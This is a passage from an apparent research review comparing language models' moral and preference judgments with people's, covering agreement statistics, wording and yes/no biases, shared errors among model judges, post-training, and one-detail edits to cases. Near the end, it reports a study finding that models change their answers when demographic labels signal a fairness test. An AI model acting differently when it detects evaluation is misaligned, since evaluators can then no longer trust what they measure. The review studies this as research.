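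Qian and colleagues also found a problem with the high kappas between networks. The 2020 study had averaged the networks' probabilities for ImageNet's narrow labels to get answers in broader categories, which made the networks favour some of the same categories. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on each network's internal activity, accuracy rose and the networks' kappas with one another fell considerably. On the monkey pictures, kappa was 0.22 between the monkeys and averaged 0.13 between monkeys and networks with trained classifiers. So there was still a gap, but it was smaller than the 2020 results suggested.

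Decision variable correlation doesn't depend on where each judge puts the threshold. Suppose a person and a model rank 100 acts identically from least to most wrong, but the person condemns the worst 50 and the model only the worst 30. Their decision variables have a rank correlation of 1, but they agree on 80 acts and have a response kappa of 0.6. To compare their criteria, we need both the correlation, which shows that they order the acts in the same way, and the verdicts, which show that the model is more lenient.

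Nobody has comparable recordings of people making moral judgments. The nearest substitute is to have people and models rate how wrong each act is, then correlate their ratings separately for clear and unclear acts. If they instead give one of two verdicts, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", a method Sebastian and Geisler published in 2018 can estimate the correlation from those choices alone.

### How consistent models are

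A model's reliability depends on what we count as asking the same question again. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, measured by repeating the same test, from parallel-forms reliability, measured by using different prompts with the same meaning. A model that always gives the same answer to one prompt has perfect test-retest reliability, even if trivial rewording would reverse the answer.

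*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured both, using 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose among five verdicts about who was at fault:

| Change | Verdicts that changed, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None (not all of three runs matched) | 8.3% | 3.9–13.4% |
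| Small edits to irrelevant details | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% | 47–69% |

On average, small edits changed no more verdicts than repetition did. But GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, changed 7.3% of its verdicts after small edits and only 3.9% on repetition, so the edits probably had some effect on it.

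The 55% needs more caution because some of it comes from translating advice into verdicts. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, and another model had to work out which verdict the advice implied. When two people did the same for 100 responses, they chose the same verdict out of five only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the response blamed the narrator.

 

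Newer models are also fairly consistent when cases are reworded. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical cases with conflicting values. On average, rewording changed fewer than 9% of the models' decisions and plain repetition changed 3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models each kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded scenarios, though ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate.

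The form of the answer can matter much more. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten recent models 20 dilemmas in which one option does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good. Huang asked in some versions whether the model approved of this option and in others whether it opposed it, and varied the order and labels of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning mostly said "no" to both questions. It scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"), although some of its answers were unusable.

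If we had asked Sonnet 4.5 only whether it approved, it would have looked highly reliable and firmly opposed to the option. After correcting for noise, we would have attributed its disagreements with people to a different moral criterion, when much of the cause was a bias toward answering "no".

Reversing the question doesn't catch every bias of this kind. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without extended reasoning, scored only −0.08 on the same scale. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model still favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, by 0.42 out of a possible 1. More reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others.

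These effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and almost vanished where it clearly favored one option. Verdicts in the Reddit study also changed most often where a model's repeated answers already varied. A model's reliability on obvious cases is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on close ones, which matter most for comparing criteria.

Letting models answer in their own words helped. Huang asked them to state a decision between the two options and had two other models classify it. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the responses, and the decisions correlated well with the models' graded ratings (median 0.87). Free-form answers probably worked better here than in the Reddit study because Huang explicitly asked for a decision. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) also found that changing the moral term in the question changed 27% of answers when models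 chose a label but only 8% when they wrote a sentence.

Older models were often far less stable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare. This is a reason to distrust early comparisons between models and people that used a single prompt, but not a reason to assume that current models are equally unstable.

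When comparing a model with people, researchers should measure the model's reliability across several wordings and answer orders, not by repeating one prompt. People should get the same variations where possible, since wording and order affect them too.

High reliability doesn't make a model's judgments sound. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral argument. Reversing the options then changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3% before training. But when the researchers presented the same conflict from each party's side, the model still sided with the narrator 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training.

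## Results of case-by-case comparisons between language models and people

No published study seems to have calculated error consistency between language models and people on moral or preference judgments and compared it with a human ceiling. Several studies come close by comparing verdicts case by case, but most of them lack a human ceiling, and some include no human judges.

### Rating AI responses

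The fairest comparison is in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), because it always correlates one judge with one other judge rather than with the less noisy average of several people. Five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, rated 1,182 answers, each also rated by three people. Language models had given these answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. On one of the scales, using the average would have raised the models' correlation with people from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between people.

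| What the judges rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Models' consensus and people's consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Whether the answer did what the question required | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

On the first two scales, models agreed with one another about as closely as people did, but they agreed with people much less. On the third scale, where raters could check the answer against specific requirements, most of this gap disappeared. This fits *EUDAIMONIA*, where a model that applied an explicit rule agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

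The last column corrects for noise as in the previous section, but uses the agreement within each group in place of a judge's reliability. For the first scale, the corrected correlation is 0.21 / √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.58. This estimates the correlation between the average of very many such models and the average of very many such people. So the models' shared view of acceptable language overlaps with people's, but adding more models of the same kind would not raise the correlation above about 0.58.

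These correlations don't show what the models weigh differently. Mukherjee and colleagues call the first two scales subjective, but whether an answer contains made-up information is a question of fact. The models may have used facts that the raters didn't check, in which case the two groups differed in their information rather than their criteria.

The same paper includes a test of preferences, in which 14 models chose the better of two answers to a health question. Over 2,430 pairs, kappa averaged 0.445 between models but only 0.128 between models and people. The dataset combines its annotators' judgments into a single set of labels, so it can't show how much people agree with each other. Without that comparison, 0.128 could be poor or close to the best possible.

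### Averages that match

Studies that average over cases report much higher figures. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts into questions with four possible actions, each expressing a different one of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence or power. They gave the questions to ten models and a sample of the questions to 47 Americans, then counted how often each model and person chose each value. The average frequencies for people and models had a correlation of 0.99. On a questionnaire that asks about values directly, the correlation was 0.91.

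These correlations don't measure agreement on single cases. Suppose people choose security when a job is at stake and benevolence when a friend is in trouble, and a model does the reverse. If the two situations are equally common, the model and people will have identical profiles even though they disagree in every case.

Huang and colleagues also found that the profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this contrast comes from the amount of data. Each person answered just over 100 questions, so if someone picks a value 10% of the time, the estimate of that share has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Most of the models answered 75,000 prompts, which reduces the standard error to about 0.1 points. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4% of the time. People probably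 do differ from one another more than the models do, but by less than these ranges suggest.

Even when ratings are compared situation by situation, a high correlation can hide large differences. A team led by Matthew Grizzard compared ratings from two older OpenAI models with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlation was high, but the ratings differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. This barely lowers the correlation, which measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

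Averaging ratings can also raise the correlation between people's and language models' judgments. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and language models rated traits such as guardedness in 300 responses from 25 AI models. Their guardedness ratings had a correlation of 0.60 across single responses, and 0.78 after the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models.

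### Whether an argument changes someone's mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that changed their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum, each with one reply that changed the poster's mind and one that did not. Eight language models played the original poster and reported whether each reply had changed "their" view.

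Kappa between models and posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50%, and these kappas correspond to agreement on 54–59% of replies. With about 6,000 replies, a 95% interval extends only about 0.025 on each side, so the low scores aren't due to sampling error. Random variation in the models wasn't the main cause either, since seven of the eight were fairly stable when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment.

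But nobody knows how well another person would predict whether a poster's mind changed. Only the poster can say whether it did, so there are no two people's answers to compare. The closest figure comes from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed only 56% of the time, a kappa of about 0.12 if they chose each position equally often. A model matched the majority 72% of the time. The tasks differ, but if people agree this little about persuasion in general, the models on ChangeMyView may have predicted the posters' answers about as well as another person would have. The low kappas are therefore weak evidence that the models used different criteria from the posters.

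The models agreed with one another more, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548. The lowest kappa was between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which labeled about 80% of the replies as having changed its view, and GLM-4.7, which labeled only about 33% that way. With rates so far apart, their kappa can't exceed 0.22, and a kappa of 0.190 implies that Gemini also labeled as view-changing about 97% of the replies that GLM did. The two models seem to have ranked the replies in much the same way but applied very different thresholds.

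A change in instructions could move the threshold just as far. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, rather than respond as the poster, Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%. Kappa between its two sets of verdicts was only 0.12, but that is as high as those rates allow, so nearly every reply it accepted as an observer was one it had also accepted as the poster. The kappa alone would suggest that Gemini had changed which arguments it judged to be good.

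The best evidence that people and models use different criteria comes from the content of the replies. Chen and colleagues used nine features to predict the posters' verdicts and, separately, the models'. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both. As a reply's vocabulary differed more from the original post's, its odds of success rose with people (by 15% per standard deviation) but fell with models (by 9%). If difference in vocabulary is a fair measure of novelty, people rewarded new ideas, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the post.

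Some of the other contrasts are less certain. Chen and colleagues say that models responded more to formatting such as bullet points, but the estimated effect was almost the same for both groups (5% for models and 6% for people). The effect was statistically significant only for the models, whose analysis had eight times as many verdicts. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters and on average 24% of models, but there were only about 60 such replies.

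About 45% of the original posts defended a value judgment, and the rest defended a claim of fact or a policy. Agreement between models and posters was similar for all three, so value judgments were not especially difficult here.

### Recognising moral arguments

In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied whether people and models recognise *moralising*, which they define as using a moral value to justify a demand. An article that calls for an end to meat-eating because animals suffer is moralising, but a neutral report about research on child poverty is not. Five people and five models judged 150 short German passages. Each model judged them with seven prompts, which gave 35 sets of model verdicts.

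On average, the models called 59% of the passages moralising. Three experienced annotators averaged 38%, and two students 23–24%, although all had the same instructions. The models agreed with one another about as much as people did, and the experienced annotators agreed with one another the most.

People and models clearly opposed each other on only 12 of the 150 passages, with at least 80% of the people giving one verdict and at least 80% of the model runs giving the other. Most of the difference in rates must therefore come from passages that divided one group or both, as we would expect if the models had a lower threshold.

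Becker and colleagues conclude that models depend heavily on surface cues, citing the finding that 90% of the passages that people and models both called moralising contained many moral words, compared with 25% of those that both called neutral. But people and models agreed on these passages, so the figures can't explain why they differ on others. The review of the models' mistakes is more informative. Models often flagged passages that merely reported or quoted words such as "duty", and they missed demands that the writer only implied. This suggests that models rely on vocabulary more than people do. Removing the moral words from a passage while keeping its demand would test that directly.

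### Whether models resemble one another more than people

In the vision studies, standard networks were more consistent with one another than with people. On altered images, they were also more consistent with one another than people were. Language models showed a similar pattern in the persuasion study and in the choices between health answers. The effect was small on ordinary moral questions. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the leading models agreed with one another on 91.2% of questions (a kappa of 0.815). Pairs of people agreed on 88.1%, and the best model agreed with a single person on 83–90%.

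In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged 100 moral scenarios. Agreement among the five, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.86), and the kappa between Claude and GPT-5.5 was about 0.84. No people judged the scenarios, so we can't say whether the models agreed more with one another than with people.

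All five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the scenarios. On the other 21, alpha was only 0.08, which the paper describes as close to chance. But alpha is low largely because these 21 were selected for having at least one dissenting model. If five models chose their verdicts by coin flip, pairs of them would agree 47% of the time on scenarios selected this way. The actual pairs agreed 54% of the time, which implies that about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter.

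Extended reasoning raised agreement on these 21 scenarios from 54% to 67% of pairs. Some rise was likely anyway, because scenarios chosen for disagreement tend to show less of it on a second attempt. Across all 100 scenarios, alpha barely changed (0.79).

Models can also be decisive where people are divided. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a measure of how often judgments fall near an even split was 0.6 for people but at most 0.2 for strong models such as the Claude 4.5 series. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match the spread of human verdicts less well on ambiguous dilemmas. A single model can judge as one member of a population would without reproducing the population's divisions. But if several models settle a divisive case the same way, their agreement shouldn't reassure anyone who disagrees with the verdict.

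Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from questions with accepted answers. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by their accuracy on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. Within each group, they compared models from different developers using CAPA, their measure of how similar models' mistakes are after correcting for chance. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

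Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' free-form answers were correct. Even after controlling for accuracy, they found that all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Models' errors can also resemble people's. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and models had trouble with many of the same everyday reasoning questions, including pairs of questions that differed by a single word.

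Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closest to measuring error consistency for preferences. Their models chose the better of two AI responses, and they counted departures from a reference label as errors. They then correlated the errors, which gives the same number as kappa when two judges are equally accurate:

| Judges and response pairs | Average match with the label | Error correlation (95% interval) |
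|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 (0.15–0.25) |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 (0.42–0.68) |
| Five small open models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 (0.23–0.35) |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 (0.51–0.68) |

Mistaken labels may account for much of the 0.56 on RewardBench, because they inflate this score as they inflate error consistency. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently misjudged 4% of the pairs, each would match the labels about 92% of the time and their "errors" would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect, but they tested this on the open models, which made so many errors that a few wrong labels hardly mattered.

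This explanation works less well for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful responses, because about a quarter of its labels would have to be wrong. The figures imply that two of the three leading models chose the same response about 84% of the time, though each matched the label only 71% of the time. The models therefore shared something that the labels lacked, but without several human judges for each pair, we can't tell whether it was a different criterion or just less noise.

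Shared errors also reduce the value of a panel of models. Using the formula we applied to variants of the same story, Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ten open judges (five models with two prompts each) carry as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges deciding whether statements contradict one another were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

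A majority vote among language models can't correct a bias that they all share. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared how eight models and people chose between responses containing advertising. The majority vote of the eight models predicted people's preferences less well than one small model that the researchers had trained on human preferences.

Claims that language models are all alike still need a proper comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models write nearly interchangeable answers to open-ended requests. The original researchers compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones, and collected no answers from people. Any two writers who answer the same request will look similar by that standard.

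### What post-training changes

Developers train a *base model* to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, in which it learns to follow instructions, reason step by step, or give responses that people rate highly. Most assistants go through similar training, which could be one reason they resemble one another.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how post-training affects a model's ability to predict people's behavior. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured how much probability each model gave to what each person did. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for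 reasoning models, which is small by the usual conventions. For instruction-following models in the Qwen series, the drop grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Binz and colleagues found that models' top answers matched people's less often after post-training. Post-training may make models more confident, but that can't be the whole explanation, because greater confidence alone wouldn't change which answers they favour.

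The effect of post-training may depend on the situation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other multi-round games. The base model's predictions correlated more closely with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. Giving both versions the same prompt format narrowed this advantage but didn't remove it.

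In single-round games, post-trained models won about four times as many comparisons as base models, and in choices between lotteries they won about twice as many. They also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues think that post-training shifts predictions towards what people *should* do. This helps when people behave roughly as theory recommends, but not when they retaliate or respond to an opponent's reputation. Counts of wins don't show how large the differences were, and many of the models are closely related.

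The two studies may be compatible. Binz and colleagues used transcripts of whole sessions, so models could often learn from a participant's earlier responses. Base models may be better at continuing the pattern in those responses. Most moral tests present one scenario at a time, so they are more like the single-round games, where post-training helped.

Neither study included a human ceiling or asked models for their own moral verdicts. A post-trained model could predict people well or poorly whether or not it judges by the same considerations they do, so we can't infer from these results that post-training gives models a different moral criterion.

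There is also little direct evidence that post-training makes models' errors more alike. When Hossain and colleagues trained three open models on preferences, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training barely changed the models' accuracy, so it may have been too light to show the effect of a developer's full post-training.

Further training can also make a model more human-like if that is the training's purpose. Researchers had fine-tuned Centaur on people's responses in an earlier, smaller collection of experiments. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model on tasks outside its training data.

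## Testing criteria by changing one detail of a case

When a model and a person give different verdicts on a case, we can often find out which feature of the case caused the disagreement by changing one feature and seeing whose verdict changes.

### How to build a pair

The first step is to write down the criteria that might explain the verdicts and find a case on which they conflict. The nurse who reads a celebrity's medical file is one, because it separates the judge who condemns harm from the judge who condemns rule-breaking. The next step is to write versions that each change one thing:

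| Version | Judge who condemns harm | Judge who condemns rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse reads the file and tells nobody | Lets it pass | Condemns it |
| She also tells the celebrity's employer, who fires him | Condemns it | Condemns it |
| The hospital lets staff read any file, and she tells nobody | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |

Adding the employer changes only the first judge's verdict, and adding the permission changes only the second's. We can therefore learn more about a model's criterion from whether its verdict changes after each edit than from its verdict on the original case.

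People and models then judge both versions, and we compare how far each group moves:

shift = rating after the edit − rating before it

Subtracting one version's rating from the other's removes any difference that affects both versions equally. If a model rates every act one point more harshly than people do, its changes in rating can still match theirs. Yes/no verdicts are less informative, because a strict judge may condemn both versions even if the edit made the act seem much worse. Ratings or answer probabilities are better, as are cases close to the boundary between yes and no.

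We need both edits that should change the verdict, such as adding harm, and edits that shouldn't, such as changing the nurse's name. If we only try irrelevant edits, a judge who condemns everything will pass, despite also ignoring everything that matters. A judge who reacts to any change of wording will seem sensitive to harm if we only try edits that add or remove it.

The cue-conflict images in the vision studies similarly change an object's texture and keep its shape. Their makers knew which answer went with which cue, but people may not react to an edited moral case as the researcher expects, so someone has to measure their reactions.

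### Small rewordings that change the meaning

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The researchers had expected the model to do badly, and they called the result "just one anecdote". They suggested that it did well because moral judgments depend heavily on features that may be easy for a model to detect, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. The model did worse where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not.

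In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of these scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, a person who cut off an elder's beard to shame him now did it to shave him. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models, including Centaur, the psychology-trained version of Llama 3.1, rated both versions ten times.

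| Judge | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

The high correlations in the first column show only an ability to tell good acts from bad ones, because all 30 original acts were clearly one or the other. We can calculate from the published averages that a judge who sorted the acts into those two groups, and gave every act in a group the same rating, would also have had a correlation of 0.99 with people.

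The baseline for the second column is 0.54, the correlation between people's ratings of the new versions and their ratings of the old ones. A model that matched people perfectly on the originals and ignored every edit would have scored 0.54. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better, and Llama and Centaur did only a little better. With 30 scenarios, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.75, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the four models.

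Individual pairs make the failure easier to see:

| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
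| Setting traps for stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's average crossed from one side of neutral to the other on eight of the 30 pairs. GPT-4o-mini's never did. People also gave 28 of the new versions an average between −2 and 2, while GPT-4o-mini put only one there. (An average near 0 can hide strong disagreement. Ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93.)

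### Whether the models only followed the words

Schröder and colleagues attribute these results to language models generalising according to how similar two texts are, not how similar their meanings are. This would be comparable to relying on texture in the image experiments.

Text similarity describes GPT-4o-mini's average behaviour fairly well, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some small edits had much larger effects than others. GPT-4o-mini's ratings shifted by 2.37 points when cats became rats and by only 0.08 when "shame" became "shave". Llama's ratings shifted nearly three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's on the same 30 edits. A more cautious reading is that these models often gave the changed word too little weight, some more than others.

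There is also evidence against the broader theory that models can't be expected to respond like people to new material. The Australian university QUT describes a 2026 study in *Nature* in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the actual results, but GPT-4 was predicting how other people would respond, not giving its own verdicts.

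Some of the researchers behind the 2023 result replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They object that many of the rewordings make no sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. The researchers collected ratings of how confusing each scenario was, wrote 72 new variations, and compared four models, including GPT-5, with 727 people. They report that models match people better on scenarios people find clear.

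The objection is reasonable for the mosquito case, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's results. We can drop the seven strangest rewordings: the kitten, the mosquito, a wife whose husband stops her from meeting aliens, enemy troops who get laid off, a pony lashed with a blade of grass, a neighbour's painted dog, and pepperoni pizza on a corpse. The other 23 pairs include easily understood cases, such as a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners. On these pairs, people's average shift is 2.10 and GPT-4o-mini's is 0.41. Their correlation on the new versions is about 0.55, hardly higher than before.

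A better objection is that all four models were old or small. The result is strong evidence that a model's judgments can correlate almost perfectly with people's while its criterion is very different, but it is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which may well detect what GPT-4o-mini missed.

### Moving for different reasons

A model can also react to an edit that matters, but differently from how people do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. The edits spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Each edit typically made models 5–15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that mostly kept to the rules shifted about as much as the others.

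The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who each saw only one version of any dilemma. Most models reacted more to the benefits than to any other detail. People reacted most to the close relationship (12.2 points), then to the suffering (10.5) and the benefits (8.3). This suggests that models and people weigh these considerations differently, which a comparison of the original verdicts would not have shown.

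*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* also concludes that agreement on the original dilemmas is weak evidence of whether a model shifts on the same dilemmas as people. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, and its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the edit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 50% and 0.09 to 0.40. These correlations are very imprecise. If about 33 people saw each version, chance alone would give each dilemma's human shift a standard error of up to 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a model with exactly the human criterion would then get a modest correlation.

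### Edits that should change nothing

In many moral dilemmas, the option that breaks a rule is also the one that requires action. A model that refuses to kill one person to save five may be following a rule against killing, or it may favour inaction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) separated these explanations by changing which option counted as doing nothing.

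Researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, used rewritten dilemmas and everyday conflicts based on Reddit posts. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a rule. So at least part of the models' apparent respect for rules was a preference for inaction.

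The effect is clearest in questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. If we had tested only one version, we would have judged the models either as altruistic as people or far more so, depending on the version.

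The second bias was the models' tendency to answer "no". Asking whether to do something and asking whether *not* to do it should produce opposite answers. On the Reddit conflicts, reversing the question shifted people's choices by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. This points to post-training as a cause, at least for one family of models. Centaur's results also show why a test needs more than one kind of edit. Centaur did well when the edit was irrelevant, but in the beard and briefcase pairs its answers shifted only about half as much as people's did.

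In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the test for inaction to 218 dilemmas. In one, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction twice but given contradictory answers about whether the deer should be put down.

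Eight models did this on 6–55% of the dilemmas. Larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family (11% against 49% for Llama 3.1). But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate, answered "yes" to both questions on 23% of the dilemmas, so it contradicted itself more often than the larger Llama model. The rates also depend on which dilemmas are used. Lee and colleagues kept dilemmas on which models playing different moral philosophers disagreed, and the average rate was 30% on those and about 12% on the rest.

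A more serious problem with reading these rates as a preference for inaction is that inaction is always the "no" answer in this design, so a model that merely tends to answer "no" gets the same score. A third question would help distinguish the two, such as whether to *let* the friend go ahead when he is about to shoot, because inaction would then be the "yes" answer.

People show some of these biases too. They often judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions, so a perfectly consistent model would differ from them. We should therefore compare a model's shift with people's shift to find out whether it uses their criterion, and with zero to find out whether it judges well.

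Irrelevant edits can also add text. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) inserted positive, neutral or negative material that had no bearing on the case. The probability that GPT-4.1 gave to the verdict "acceptable" changed by 17–27 percentage points on average. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so random variation in the answers also contributes to them.

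### Hiding a cue that the model has learned to notice

An edit can also keep every fact the same and change only how easily a model recognises one of them. *Moral Safety in LLMs* did this with race and gender. Models were asked to decide an everyday dilemma, assuming a particular person was involved. One version of the prompt stated the person's race and gender, another gave a logic puzzle from which the model could work them out, and a third left them out as a baseline.

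When the hardest puzzles replaced the labels, models turned against the option that was better for the person 4.4 percentage points more often, and towards it only 0.9 points more often. Three of the 13 models, including GPT-4o, shifted the other way. Nearly all the models worked out both race and gender more than 93% of the time, so they hadn't simply missed the information. The researchers conclude that models have learned to treat demographic labels as a sign that someone is testing their fairness.

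But the puzzle also makes the prompt longer and gives the model extra work. The researchers argue that if this had disturbed the model's answers in general, both figures would have risen equally, but the two figures come from different dilemmas. A model can switch away from the better option only where it first chose that option, and it may have been less sure of those decisions. A puzzle about something irrelevant, such as the colour of people's shirts, would show how much of the 4.4 points comes from the puzzle itself. The study also compares models' answers only with their own earlier ones, so we don't know whether people would change their answers less after solving the same puzzle.

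### When an edit changes more than one thing

Even replacing one word can change several things at once. If we ask whether a model opposes an act instead of whether it approves, the same decision calls for a different word ("no" instead of "yes"), a different position in the printed list of answers, and a negative verdict instead of an affirmative one. Huang separated these effects by varying the order and labels of the answers. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91, and the answer's position accounted for the other −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting the proposal. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects of all three kinds when it reasoned at maximum length.

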